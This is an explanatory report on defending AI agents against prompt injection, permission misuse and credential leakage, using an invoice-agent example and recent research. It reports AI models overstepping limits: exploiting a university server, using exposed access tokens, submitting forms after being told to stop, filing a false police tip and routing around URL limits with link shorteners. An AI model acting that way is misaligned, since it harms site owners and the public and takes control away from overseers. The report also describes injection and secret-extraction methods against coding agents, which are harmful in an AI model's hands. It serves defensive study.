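Without the language model, CASCADE blocked only 51 of the 5,000 texts and referred 68.5% to a person. A developer could truthfully advertise that CASCADE catches 95% of attacks, or that it wrongly blocks under 2% of honest messages, but the two figures use different conventions. Adding the language model reduces referrals to 38.6% but does not change the first column.

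The 68.5% would not apply to an ordinary mailbox, because about 70% of the test texts were attacks. Without the language model, CASCADE blocked 23 of the 1,521 honest texts and referred 155. If a company's honest invoices resembled those texts, CASCADE would wrongly block about 15 in every thousand and refer about 102. The blocks came from a component that was meant to check outgoing text for secrets but ran on the incoming text, so a question about resetting a forgotten password was enough to trigger it.

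The test set also inflated the scores. Two thirds of the texts were made by placing another text inside one of five fixed frames, and each frame appeared only with attacks or only with honest texts. A rule that checked only the frame would have caught 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms, more than CASCADE's separate engine of 93 written patterns caught. On distinct texts without frames, the full system caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of honest texts. Even these lower scores are probably optimistic, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tuned the system on the same texts and did not test adaptive attacks.

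### A planner, a reader and labels

System-level defences assume that some injected instructions will influence a model. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads it but cannot act. Later systems added labels that record where each piece of data came from.

1. An employee asks the agent to enter today's invoices as bills. The planner, a model that receives the request and the tool descriptions but no emails, writes a short program for the task.
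2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the paper merchant's email and stores it as a variable, a named container. The planner's program can use the name, but the planner never receives the text.
3. The program passes the email to the reader, a model with no tools, which returns the invoice number, date, currency and total. If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the reader may try to obey, but it has no tool for sending anything.
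4. The software gives each value a label, which records its source and who may read it. The label follows the value through every later step. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a value derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule might let an invoice supply the amount of a bill but require the bank account number to come from the supplier's existing record. Another might allow private data into an email only if every recipient has permission to read it.

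The planner's program might look like this:

```
for email in mail.find("invoices received today"):
    invoice = reader(email, "number, date, currency, total")
    supplier = accounting.find_supplier(email.sender)
    accounting.create_bill(supplier, invoice)
```

If the planner read the email directly, the software would have to treat everything the planner wrote afterwards as untrusted, and the rules would soon block most of the remaining work. The variables prevent this by letting the planner work without reading the email itself.

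The reader can still return wrong values. Injected text might make it return a total of 12,500 euros instead of 1,250, and the agent would enter the larger amount. But a fraudster could have done the same by writing 12,500 on the invoice. So the design limits the harm from a successful injection to roughly what false data could already do.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its price

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Its planner writes the program in Python, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks the labels and enforces the rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes but cannot add a new one. For example, if the plan is to email the supplier when an invoice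 lacks an order number, a supplier can trigger that email by leaving the number out. The supplier cannot make the agent write to anyone else unless the plan takes the recipient's address from the invoice. The rules on labels are meant to catch such cases.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so an employee who pastes a supplier's message into the request defeats the separation. It also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, including their descriptions, because the planner reads them. A poisoned description from a free exchange-rate connector would reach the model that the design is supposed to protect, and so would a description that changed after the company approved the connector.

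Someone must also assign the first labels correctly. When a colleague forwards the paper merchant's invoice, for example, the email comes from inside the company but the invoice comes from outside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the systems it compared specified this step well enough. One of them, Microsoft's FIDES, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

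The labels can also miss information that leaks indirectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL does not label an assignment that the program never runs. If a program changes a value only when the company's bank balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low, but it isn't labelled private. One leak reveals very little, but an attacker may be able to repeat it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated other indirect leaks. They also excluded from CaMeL's scope harm done purely through text, such as a misleading summary that an employee then believes.

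Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL than without protection. Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' own test on AgentDojo, in which an OpenAI model completed 84% of tasks without CaMeL and 77% with it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL. Later tests found larger losses. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion of a set of industrial tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

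Much of the loss occurs because the planner must write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add the exact output format to every tool description. Stronger models write better programs under these conditions, which is a reason to expect the loss to keep shrinking.

Completion rates measured during an attack can be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo sometimes overwrites the data a task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, so failing it is not evidence of how well the defence works.

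### Six design patterns

Many tasks do not need all of CaMeL's components. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns that are simpler or more general. All but the last follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must have no way to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable protection with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do. They discuss this trade-off but do not measure how it affects the number of tasks completed.

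| Pattern | Arrangement | What hostile data can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the model | It can do only what a programmer prepared |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned call, such as an email's text | It cannot choose new steps in response to the data |
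| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a simple result | Falsify the result for its own document | The task must divide into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | A planner acts, and a reader without tools handles the data | Falsify the values the reader returns | The planner cannot react to what the text says |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values within the program | The program must anticipate every case |
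| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Anything it could do before, since the pattern targets hostile requests | The answer cannot draw on the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain map-reduce with an example in which an agent must find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself classified as one.

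The invoice agent needs more than a yes or no, but most of its fields have a narrow form. Software can check that a total is a number and that a date is in a valid format, which leaves no room for a written instruction. The description of the goods is free text, so the safest choice is to leave it out of anything a model reads later, though an accountant might want it.

Several systems from 2026 try to recover some of the lost freedom. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the reader may keep its tools, but once it has read untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source. After reading the merchant's invoice, it could do only what the merchant has permission to do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) treats the planner, the agent's main model, as a possible attacker and relies on a compiler that checks the agent's code before it runs. The company must then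 trust the compiler, its supporting software and any local model it uses for the most sensitive data.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses the more basic problem of telling a leak from useful work. An agent that answers an email about a meeting has to reveal something from the calendar. The paper's definition of security compares the agent's actions with a plan fixed before the agent read any untrusted text. The agent is secure in making a disclosure that the plan included, but the system has failed if injected text causes the agent to release a secret that the plan never releases. Because security is judged against the plan, a careless request can still authorise too much.

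### When text passes to another agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One might search the mailbox, another manage the accounts, and a third coordinate the other two. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. In their experiment, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. All three agents ran CaMeL, but the messaging agent also emailed the data to that address.

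The first two agents had handled the database text correctly, as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the text into its request to the messaging agent, and CaMeL treats requests as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also proved that if agents can pass on results in their requests to one another, any system of this kind with two or more agents and at least one untrusted source lacks the guarantee as a whole.

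Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving planner can use by name but cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered the task completion rate on the industrial test by 3.2 percentage points, or by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

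These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defence, so the scores of zero are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined attacker. The proof and the redesign are stronger evidence. They apply even if each agent comes from a different vendor, but a company could then adopt the solution only if all the vendors supported it.

### Adaptive tests of system-level defences

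System-level defences have had much less adaptive testing than filters. In Ma and colleagues' tests, rewording an attack did not get it past the label checks of CaMeL and a related system, ROPE, as long as their rules were correct. A system-level defence that uses a model to judge hostile text has some of the same weakness as a filter. DRIFT also restricts the agent's actions, but it uses a language model to judge whether a text conflicts with the user's task, and it did worse. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

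Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds such tools, tested Progent, a policy checker that compares each proposed action with written rules. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under those attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6% of cases. However, the researchers used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they acknowledge that the 2.6% figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

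For now, the case for system-level defences is based more on how they work than on attempts to break them. It is still stronger than the case for filters, because a rule that blocks every email to an unknown address works however persuasive the request is. However, Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same fixed tests once made researchers confident in filters too. Their experiment also did not test whether an attacker could achieve a goal using only actions that the rules allow.

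A company that connects its mailbox and accounting service through a commercial chatbot usually can't install these defences itself. Willison notes that the design patterns help people who build applications, not users who combine tools themselves. Those users must either rely on the chatbot's developer for protection or avoid the lethal trifecta.

### The generated adapter as a defence

A generated adapter is a simpler defence, because no model reads the live data once the code exists. The adapter processes a sentence telling the reader to forward the mailbox as a string of characters, however persuasive the wording.

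Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this arrangement for an agent that answers questions from a database. The model writes code to query and analyse the data but never receives the results, so text in the database cannot influence it. However, the model also cannot judge whether the results answer the question. At the invoice company, it could not notice that an invoice looks odd. A generated adapter is also of little use for a mailbox full of PDFs in different layouts, because a model has to read them. The adapter can still convert a value wrongly or contain an ordinary programming flaw, such as an SQL injection vulnerability.

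This protection begins only after the model has generated the code. If the company gives the model a real invoice as its sample, hostile text in that invoice could influence the code. The result might be worse than an injection during direct conversion, because the altered code would run on every later invoice from every supplier that uses the format. The company can avoid this by giving the model a written schema and an invented sample, and by having a programmer read the code before it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advise running generated code in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the connections it needs. A converter doesn't need internet access, so the sandbox should block it.

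Each change in the merchant's format reopens the risk, because the model has to write the code again. Automatic repair makes this more serious. If the software responds to a failed conversion by sending the invoice to the model and asking for new code, anyone who can send an invoice can choose the sample by sending one that does not convert. A safer system would set the failed invoice aside and leave it to an employee to regenerate the code.

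The adapter also doesn't protect agents that read the text later. It may faithfully copy the merchant's description of the goods, including a hostile sentence, into the accounting service. Weeks later, another agent reads the company's bills to prepare a monthly report, and the sentence reaches a model for the first time. That agent may have been set up to trust everything in the company's own books. Labels could prevent this only if they stayed with the text in storage, and a typical accounting record has no field for them. Without one, the company can drop free text during conversion, or treat anything that originally came from outside as untrusted, however long it has been in the accounts.

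## Misuse of the agent's permissions, and ways to limit them

An agent can do harm with the permissions its owner gave it, even if every password stays secret and every service works as designed. For example, a company might let its invoice agent read all the bills in the accounting service and answer emails from suppliers. A supplier could then find out what the company pays a competing supplier just by asking the agent. The problem is older than language models, and computer scientists call a program that misuses its permissions at someone else's request a confused deputy.

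### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

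A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had one permission from Tymshare, for the statistics, and another from the customer, for the customer's own files. When it opened a file, it could not indicate which permission it was using. The permission from Tymshare was an example of ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes, whatever the reason.

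Tymshare could have made the compiler reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had good reason to write there. The company did let programs choose between two permissions, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and also grants permission to use it. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how this works on a modern system. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited permissions and passes the open file to the compiler. A customer without access to the billing file could not open it to pass it on.

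An ordinary access token is more like the compiler's permission than a capability. The invoice agent's accounting token gives it access to every bill, and the agent separately specifies which bill to use, perhaps with a number it found in an email.

### A wrong transfer made of permitted calls

Suppose the paper merchant emails to ask for a list of unpaid bills so that it can check its own books. The company has told the agent to enter invoices and answer suppliers' routine questions. The agent makes three calls.

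| Call | Why the service accepts it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the new email | The mail token permits reading | Nothing |
| List unpaid bills | The accounting token covers all bills | The merchant asked, but the list includes every supplier |
| Reply with the list attached | The mail token permits sending | The merchant has no right to see the other suppliers' bills |

Each request carries a valid token and stays within the token's scope, yet the company has disclosed its debts to an outsider. Neither service can detect this, because the accounting service never receives the email that prompted the request, and the mail service has no record of who may see which bills.

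Prompt injection is only one way to cause such misuse. Here the agent was answering suppliers, as the company had asked, but made a mistake about what the merchant could see. At Tymshare, a file name was enough to cause the misuse, and no language model was involved. An injection can also do harm without misusing a permission, for example by making the agent give an employee a misleading summary.

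The tokens in this example never left the company's own set-up, so this was not credential theft, in which an attacker obtains a token and uses it independently of its owner. If the company replaced all the tokens, the agent would make the same mistake with the new ones. A credential broker, which keeps tokens away from the model, would not prevent the mistake either, because the agent could still make every permitted request through the broker.

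### Two safe decisions that exposed secrets

In 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, whose agents test other software for weaknesses, found the same kind of failure in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Software projects run these agents in automated pipelines to process bug reports from the public without a person checking each step.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a typical sequence. A stranger posts a bug report that contains commands for the agent's computer. The software around the model approves a command because it looks safe, and the agent then posts the output publicly by default. Running a read-only command is safe if the output stays private, and publishing output is safe if it contains no secrets, but no check covered the combination, and Anthropic's pipeline exposed secrets. Meged regards prompt injection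 as only the delivery mechanism. He thinks the vulnerability was that later steps relied on an earlier approval without checking whether it still applied.

Meged tested each company's own code repository with the settings it supplied or recommended, so customers' mistakes cannot explain the results. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports how the failures differed:

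- **Anthropic's Claude Code** applied 23 checks for hidden commands. One check treated an option for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, as harmless text, but Git interpreted it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that the software approved automatically. Later he used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
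- **Google's Gemini CLI** removed secrets from the process that ran a command, but that process could read them from the one that had started it. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model.
- **OpenAI's Codex** ran in two stages that shared a workspace. An attacker could make the first stage write instructions to a file, which the second stage, with greater permissions, loaded as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages into isolated jobs.

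The companies have fixed all these flaws, but SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories. Meged's demonstrations do not show how often real attackers succeed, but his advice applies to the invoice agent. The company should trace what happens to each result after the agent obtains it. For example, it may be reasonable to let the agent read a bill to look for duplicates, but require another check before the contents go into an email.

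### Three weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol

The connectors themselves can make misuse easier. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, analysed an early version of the MCP specification from December 2024 and identified three weaknesses that would affect every program that followed it:

- **Unverified capabilities.** A server announces what it can do, and the client has no means of checking this. A server that claims only to supply data can later use other functions.
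- **Sampling without a marked origin.** Sampling lets a server ask the host's language model to complete a text. The server can label its text as if the user had written it, and none of the three host applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined displayed the difference.
- **Implicit trust between servers.** Results from one server go into the same sequence of text as results from all the others, so a malicious server can influence calls to an honest one.

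To measure the effect, Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers with three models from 2024. They adapted 710 from existing tests and wrote 137 for features of MCP. For comparison, they connected the same tools to the models without MCP. They then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. It requires servers to present signed certificates for their capabilities, authenticates every message, marks the origin of sampling requests and asks the user before data passes from one server to another.

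| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

When an attacker controlled one server, the attack success rate rose with the number of connected servers, from 47.8% with that server alone to 58.4% with two and 78.3% with five. Telling the agent in its prompt never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the rate of attacks across servers only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

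There are reasons to be cautious about the large fall from 52.8% to 12.4%. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who tried to get around AttestMCP itself, and such attackers have defeated many other defences that had good first results. The result for attacks across servers also fits poorly with a separate test in the same paper, where asking the user about each transfer left a success rate of 31.7% and only a complete ban on transfers reduced it to 8.7%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, yet its rate was also 8.7%. Its other protections may account for the difference, or the result may reflect a complete ban on transfers. Such a ban would make the invoice agent useless, since its job is to pass data from one server to another.

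### A company service in a personal account

An employee can also give an agent valid permissions under the wrong account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes an employee with a work account on the messaging service Slack and a personal Claude account. The company has approved Claude's Slack connector. The employee adds the connector while signed in to the personal Claude account and agrees when Slack asks for consent. The personal account can then read the company's messages.

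The consent screen looks the same whichever Claude account is in use. Anthropic's server handles the login for all its users and sends Slack the same client identifier each time, so Slack can't identify the Claude account that will hold the access. An employee can connect a work Slack account to a personal Claude account by mistake, most easily in a browser with work and personal profiles open side by side, or deliberately, to take data out of the company.

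If this happened with the mailbox in the invoice example, the supplier correspondence would enter the employee's private chat history. The company's agreement with the AI provider, including any promise not to train models on its data, would not cover those chats. The employee could keep them after leaving the job, and other connectors on the personal account might also receive the data. The company could not detect the connection from Slack's side or from network traffic, because both would look normal.

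Bold Security sells software that monitors employees' devices, and it presents those devices as the place where companies can detect the problem. The company describes how data could leak, not a known theft. However, the design it describes would make accidental leaks hard to count, and approving a connector does not determine which account may use it.

### Misuse without an attacker

Agents sometimes misuse permissions even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies, during tests and internal use. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described the real-world impact as minimal. The Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to address such incidents and notify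 affected parties.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

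Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. In another case, a local government's online map sent every visitor's browser a settings file containing working access tokens. Claude Mythos 5 took the tokens and used them to retrieve data that the government normally charged for.

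These models had too much ambient authority, as confused deputies do, but they were not confused deputies themselves because no outsider was using that authority. A tool that can open any page and submit any form can also submit the wrong one. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If the accounting service rejected a bill because the supplier had no tax number on file, the agent might keep trying and create a new supplier with an invented number, whereas an employee would probably stop and ask.

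### Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens

The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer permissions. The invoice agent needs to read one mail folder, look up suppliers and create draft bills. It doesn't need to send mail, change bank details or approve payments. In the earlier example, an agent without permission to send mail could not have disclosed the list of unpaid bills.

OAuth supports narrow scopes, but its usual design fits agents poorly. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the standard assumes a person who is present to consent and a single step from one program to one service. The paper finds that developers who apply OAuth to agents without changes tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token or to give it a broad key that does not expire. Both practices make it harder to establish who did what.

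Short-lived tokens limit how long misuse can continue, but an agent that works overnight needs to renew them, which it can do with a refresh token without asking the user again. Step-up authorisation lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when a task requires them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that under the current version of MCP, clients are meant to keep the scopes they have already requested when they request more. An agent can therefore finish a long task with more permissions than the last step needs.

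Scopes are also coarse. A scope may permit the agent to create bills, but it usually cannot restrict the agent to bills under 2,000 euros or to suppliers already on file.

### Delegation and signed permission documents

When an agent uses an employee's login, the accounting service records that the employee created the bill. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. With delegation, the access token names both the employee who granted the authority and the agent using it. The service can then record the two separately and could also apply stricter limits to the agent than to the employee.

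*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a cryptographically signed credential that identifies the user and the agent and lists what the agent may do and in what context. The signature lets a service verify that the user issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since. A prompt that tells the agent to stay within a budget does not give the service anything to verify, and it fails if the model ignores it.

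The document can also describe the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to everything, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. If the agent had presented a document stating that it handled only text, the portal could have requested a human review.

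They also propose separate credentials for work and personal use, so that a service could reject a request that crosses the boundary. This would address the confusion between Claude accounts only if the credential identified the account that would hold the data and Slack checked it. Delegation credentials work only with services that support them. They also record who authorised an action, but not whether the action was sensible. In the example of the unpaid bills, the list would still go to the merchant even if the delegation record correctly named the employee and the agent.

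### A permission rule for the invoice agent

A policy checker like Progent can apply written rules to values that a scope ignores. The company might write this rule for its agent:

```
Agent:       invoice agent
Acting for:  accounts department
Valid:       1 to 31 December 2026

ALLOW  read mail in the folder "Invoices"
ALLOW  look up a supplier
ALLOW  create a draft bill
  IF   the supplier is already on file
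  AND  the bank account on the invoice matches the file
  AND  the total is between 0 and 2,000 EUR
DENY   everything else
```

The paper merchant's invoice for 1,250 euros, with the usual bank account, meets all the conditions, so the checker allows a draft bill. If an email then leads the agent to try to change the merchant's bank account, the checker blocks the attempt because the rule does not mention such changes.

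A harder case arises if the merchant sends a second invoice with the same number, marked "corrected", for 1,350 euros. It meets every condition, so the checker would allow it, and the company might later pay both bills. A condition that blocked repeated invoice numbers would prevent this but also reject genuine corrections. The company probably needs a third outcome besides allowing and denying:

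```
ASK    a person in accounts
  IF   the invoice number is already in the books
```

Rules tend to grow as such cases appear. At Tymshare, the conditions under which a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen uses of "and" or "or". Hardy recalled that each new permission created security problems and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. South and colleagues propose translating permissions from ordinary language into structured rules that people can audit, which would help a company whose accountants can't program. If a language model does the translation, someone should check the result, because a mistake in a rule affects every invoice the rule covers.

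Such checks probably add little delay. The certificate and message checks in AttestMCP took a median of 8.3 milliseconds on first contact and 2.4 milliseconds afterwards, while a language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. A policy checker does different work, but comparing an amount with a limit is also quick.

Blocked work is a larger drawback. In Maloyan and Namiot's test of isolation between servers, the agent completed 94.2% of tasks with no restriction, 87.4% when a user had to approve transfers, and 61.8% when transfers were forbidden. These figures don't measure false alarms alone, because tasks can fail for other reasons, but the drop suggests that much useful work depends on the same data flows that attackers exploit.

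Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Classifiers are less predictable than written rules. They can catch behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, such as the attack on the university's server, but they can also misjudge an action that a written rule would have handled correctly.

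### What a sandbox can contain

A sandbox for the invoice agent could allow connections only to the mailbox and the accounting service. For example, this would prevent the agent from submitting forms on a police website or taking tokens from a government map.

A sandboxed agent could still misuse the two services it needs. The disclosure of the unpaid bills used only permitted connections, so a sandbox would not have prevented it. Sandboxes also depend on a correct list of what needs protection. Codex's sandbox had a list of protected file paths, but Meged found a file outside that list that could carry instructions into the next stage.

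An agent can also use the connections it is allowed to make to get around a restriction. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to prevent injection attacks, and several Claude models used free link-shortening services to get around the limit. A company that wants its agent to reach only two services should block all other addresses by default, because a list of forbidden sites will always be incomplete.

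### Human approval and approval fatigue

The company can require an employee to approve certain actions. The current version of MCP has a standard way to do this during a tool call. The server replies that it needs more input, the client asks the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. In the MCP release post, a manager at the database company Supabase says its tools will be able to ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. *AI Identity* describes a standard called CIBA that lets someone approve a request from a different device than the one where it began.

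Approval works only if the person reads the request. Maloyan and Namiot warn that their results assume careful users and that people who receive many requests may start clicking "Allow" out of habit. Claude Code asks before it runs a command, but its option "Yes, and don't ask again" saves the approved command in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, each of which probably reflects at least one standing approval. The count is some evidence of how readily developers stop reviewing, but it does not separate careless approvals from sensible ones, such as permanent approval of a harmless command.

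A company can reduce fatigue by asking employees for approval less often. If it received a thousand invoices a month and an employee spent thirty seconds approving each one, the work would take more than eight hours, and the employee would have little reason to expect a problem in any one invoice. With the rule above, the employee would review only unusual cases, such as repeated invoice numbers. Each request should show the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the original invoice, because a message that the agent wants to "create a bill" gives the employee nothing to check.

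The approval must also apply to the step that has the consequence. Haiku 4.5 submitted forms because it wrongly predicted that a confirmation page would follow. The accounting service should therefore hold the bill as a draft until the employee approves it, so that the same mistake does not finalize the bill.

### Rollback

Rollback, which restores the state that existed before an action, is attractive for agents because nobody can anticipate every mistake. South and colleagues point to research on software that validates and reverses agents' actions. To roll back the invoice agent's changes, the company would need a log of each change, with the old value and the email that led to it.

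Some of the agent's actions are easier to undo than others. An employee can easily delete a draft bill or restore changed bank account details, but restoring the details doesn't recover money the company has already paid to a fraudster. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. The company should therefore let the agent act freely on drafts and require approval before payments and outgoing messages.

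Rollback also depends on someone noticing the error. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The tip had little effect because the police system had marked it as spam. A wrong bill that went unnoticed for the same ten weeks might affect tax returns and monthly reports, and deleting the bill would not correct them.

### Authorisation and identity standards in 2026

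The MCP release of July 2026 tightened several login rules. An agent may deal with many servers, each with its own authorisation service, so an attacker could try to pass off one service's response as another's. Authorisation services should now identify themselves in their responses, and clients must check that identity before they continue. Clients must also keep each service's credentials separate. The release replaces automatic client registration with metadata documents that describe each client, although the old method still works for now. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) says the specification also binds each token to its intended server, which makes the token harder to reuse elsewhere.

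Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension released in June, lets an organisation manage access to MCP servers centrally, so that employees no longer set up each connection themselves. This could reduce confusion between work and personal accounts, but probably only if services such as Slack also stop allowing access to company data through the ordinary consent process.

Tabata emphasises that the July changes apply established OAuth practice to agents and introduce no fundamentally new ideas. They help a service identify the caller and the authorisation service that vouches for it, but they don't determine whether a permitted call serves the right person. Of the weaknesses that Maloyan and Namiot identified, the release deals most directly with sampling, which it deprecates. Sampling will keep working for at least a year, but new software should not use it.

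Official standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It covers basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity should last beyond one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that the agency intends to adapt existing standards such as OAuth. The agency also wants to examine logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority.

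The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of an Identiverse conference session. The description refers to a planned demonstration project, but on its web page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST still calls the project "potential" and asks for feedback on its scope. For now, a company can distinguish between an employee and that employee's agent in its accounting records only if its accounting service supports this.

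## Credential leakage and how to keep secrets from the agent

The invoice agent has one token for the mailbox and another for the accounting service. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026, *CapSeal*). A thief with the accounting token could read the company's bills without emailing the agent or fooling a model.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines credential leakage as the exposure of authentication material to a recipient or channel that a piece of software neither declares nor needs for its stated function. For an agent, the test is what its task declares and needs. Sending a token to the accounting service is not leakage, because the service requires it to accept a bill, but a copy in a chat history is, because entering the bill doesn't require one there. The definition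 covers accidental exposure and theft, but not misuse of a token's permissions while the token stays where it belongs.

### Where copies of a token form

Ideally, the accounting token exists in one place, and the connector adds it to each request. But setting up and debugging an agent tends to create more copies. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a chat spreads to systems built to keep text and make it searchable. The table lists the places where the invoice company might find its accounting token.

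| Place | How the token gets there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An employee pastes it into the chat to help the agent connect | The AI provider and anyone with access to the chat history |
| Configuration file | A developer saves it next to the adapter's code | Anyone who can open or download the file |
| Tool output | The connector includes it in a result or an error message | The model, the AI provider and possibly other tools |
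| Log | A debugging line records a whole request, token included | Staff and programs with access to the logs |
| Memory | The agent saves the connection details for next time | Anyone who uses the agent in a later conversation |
| Adapter vendor's store | The vendor keeps it to make requests for the company | The vendor and anyone who breaks into its systems |

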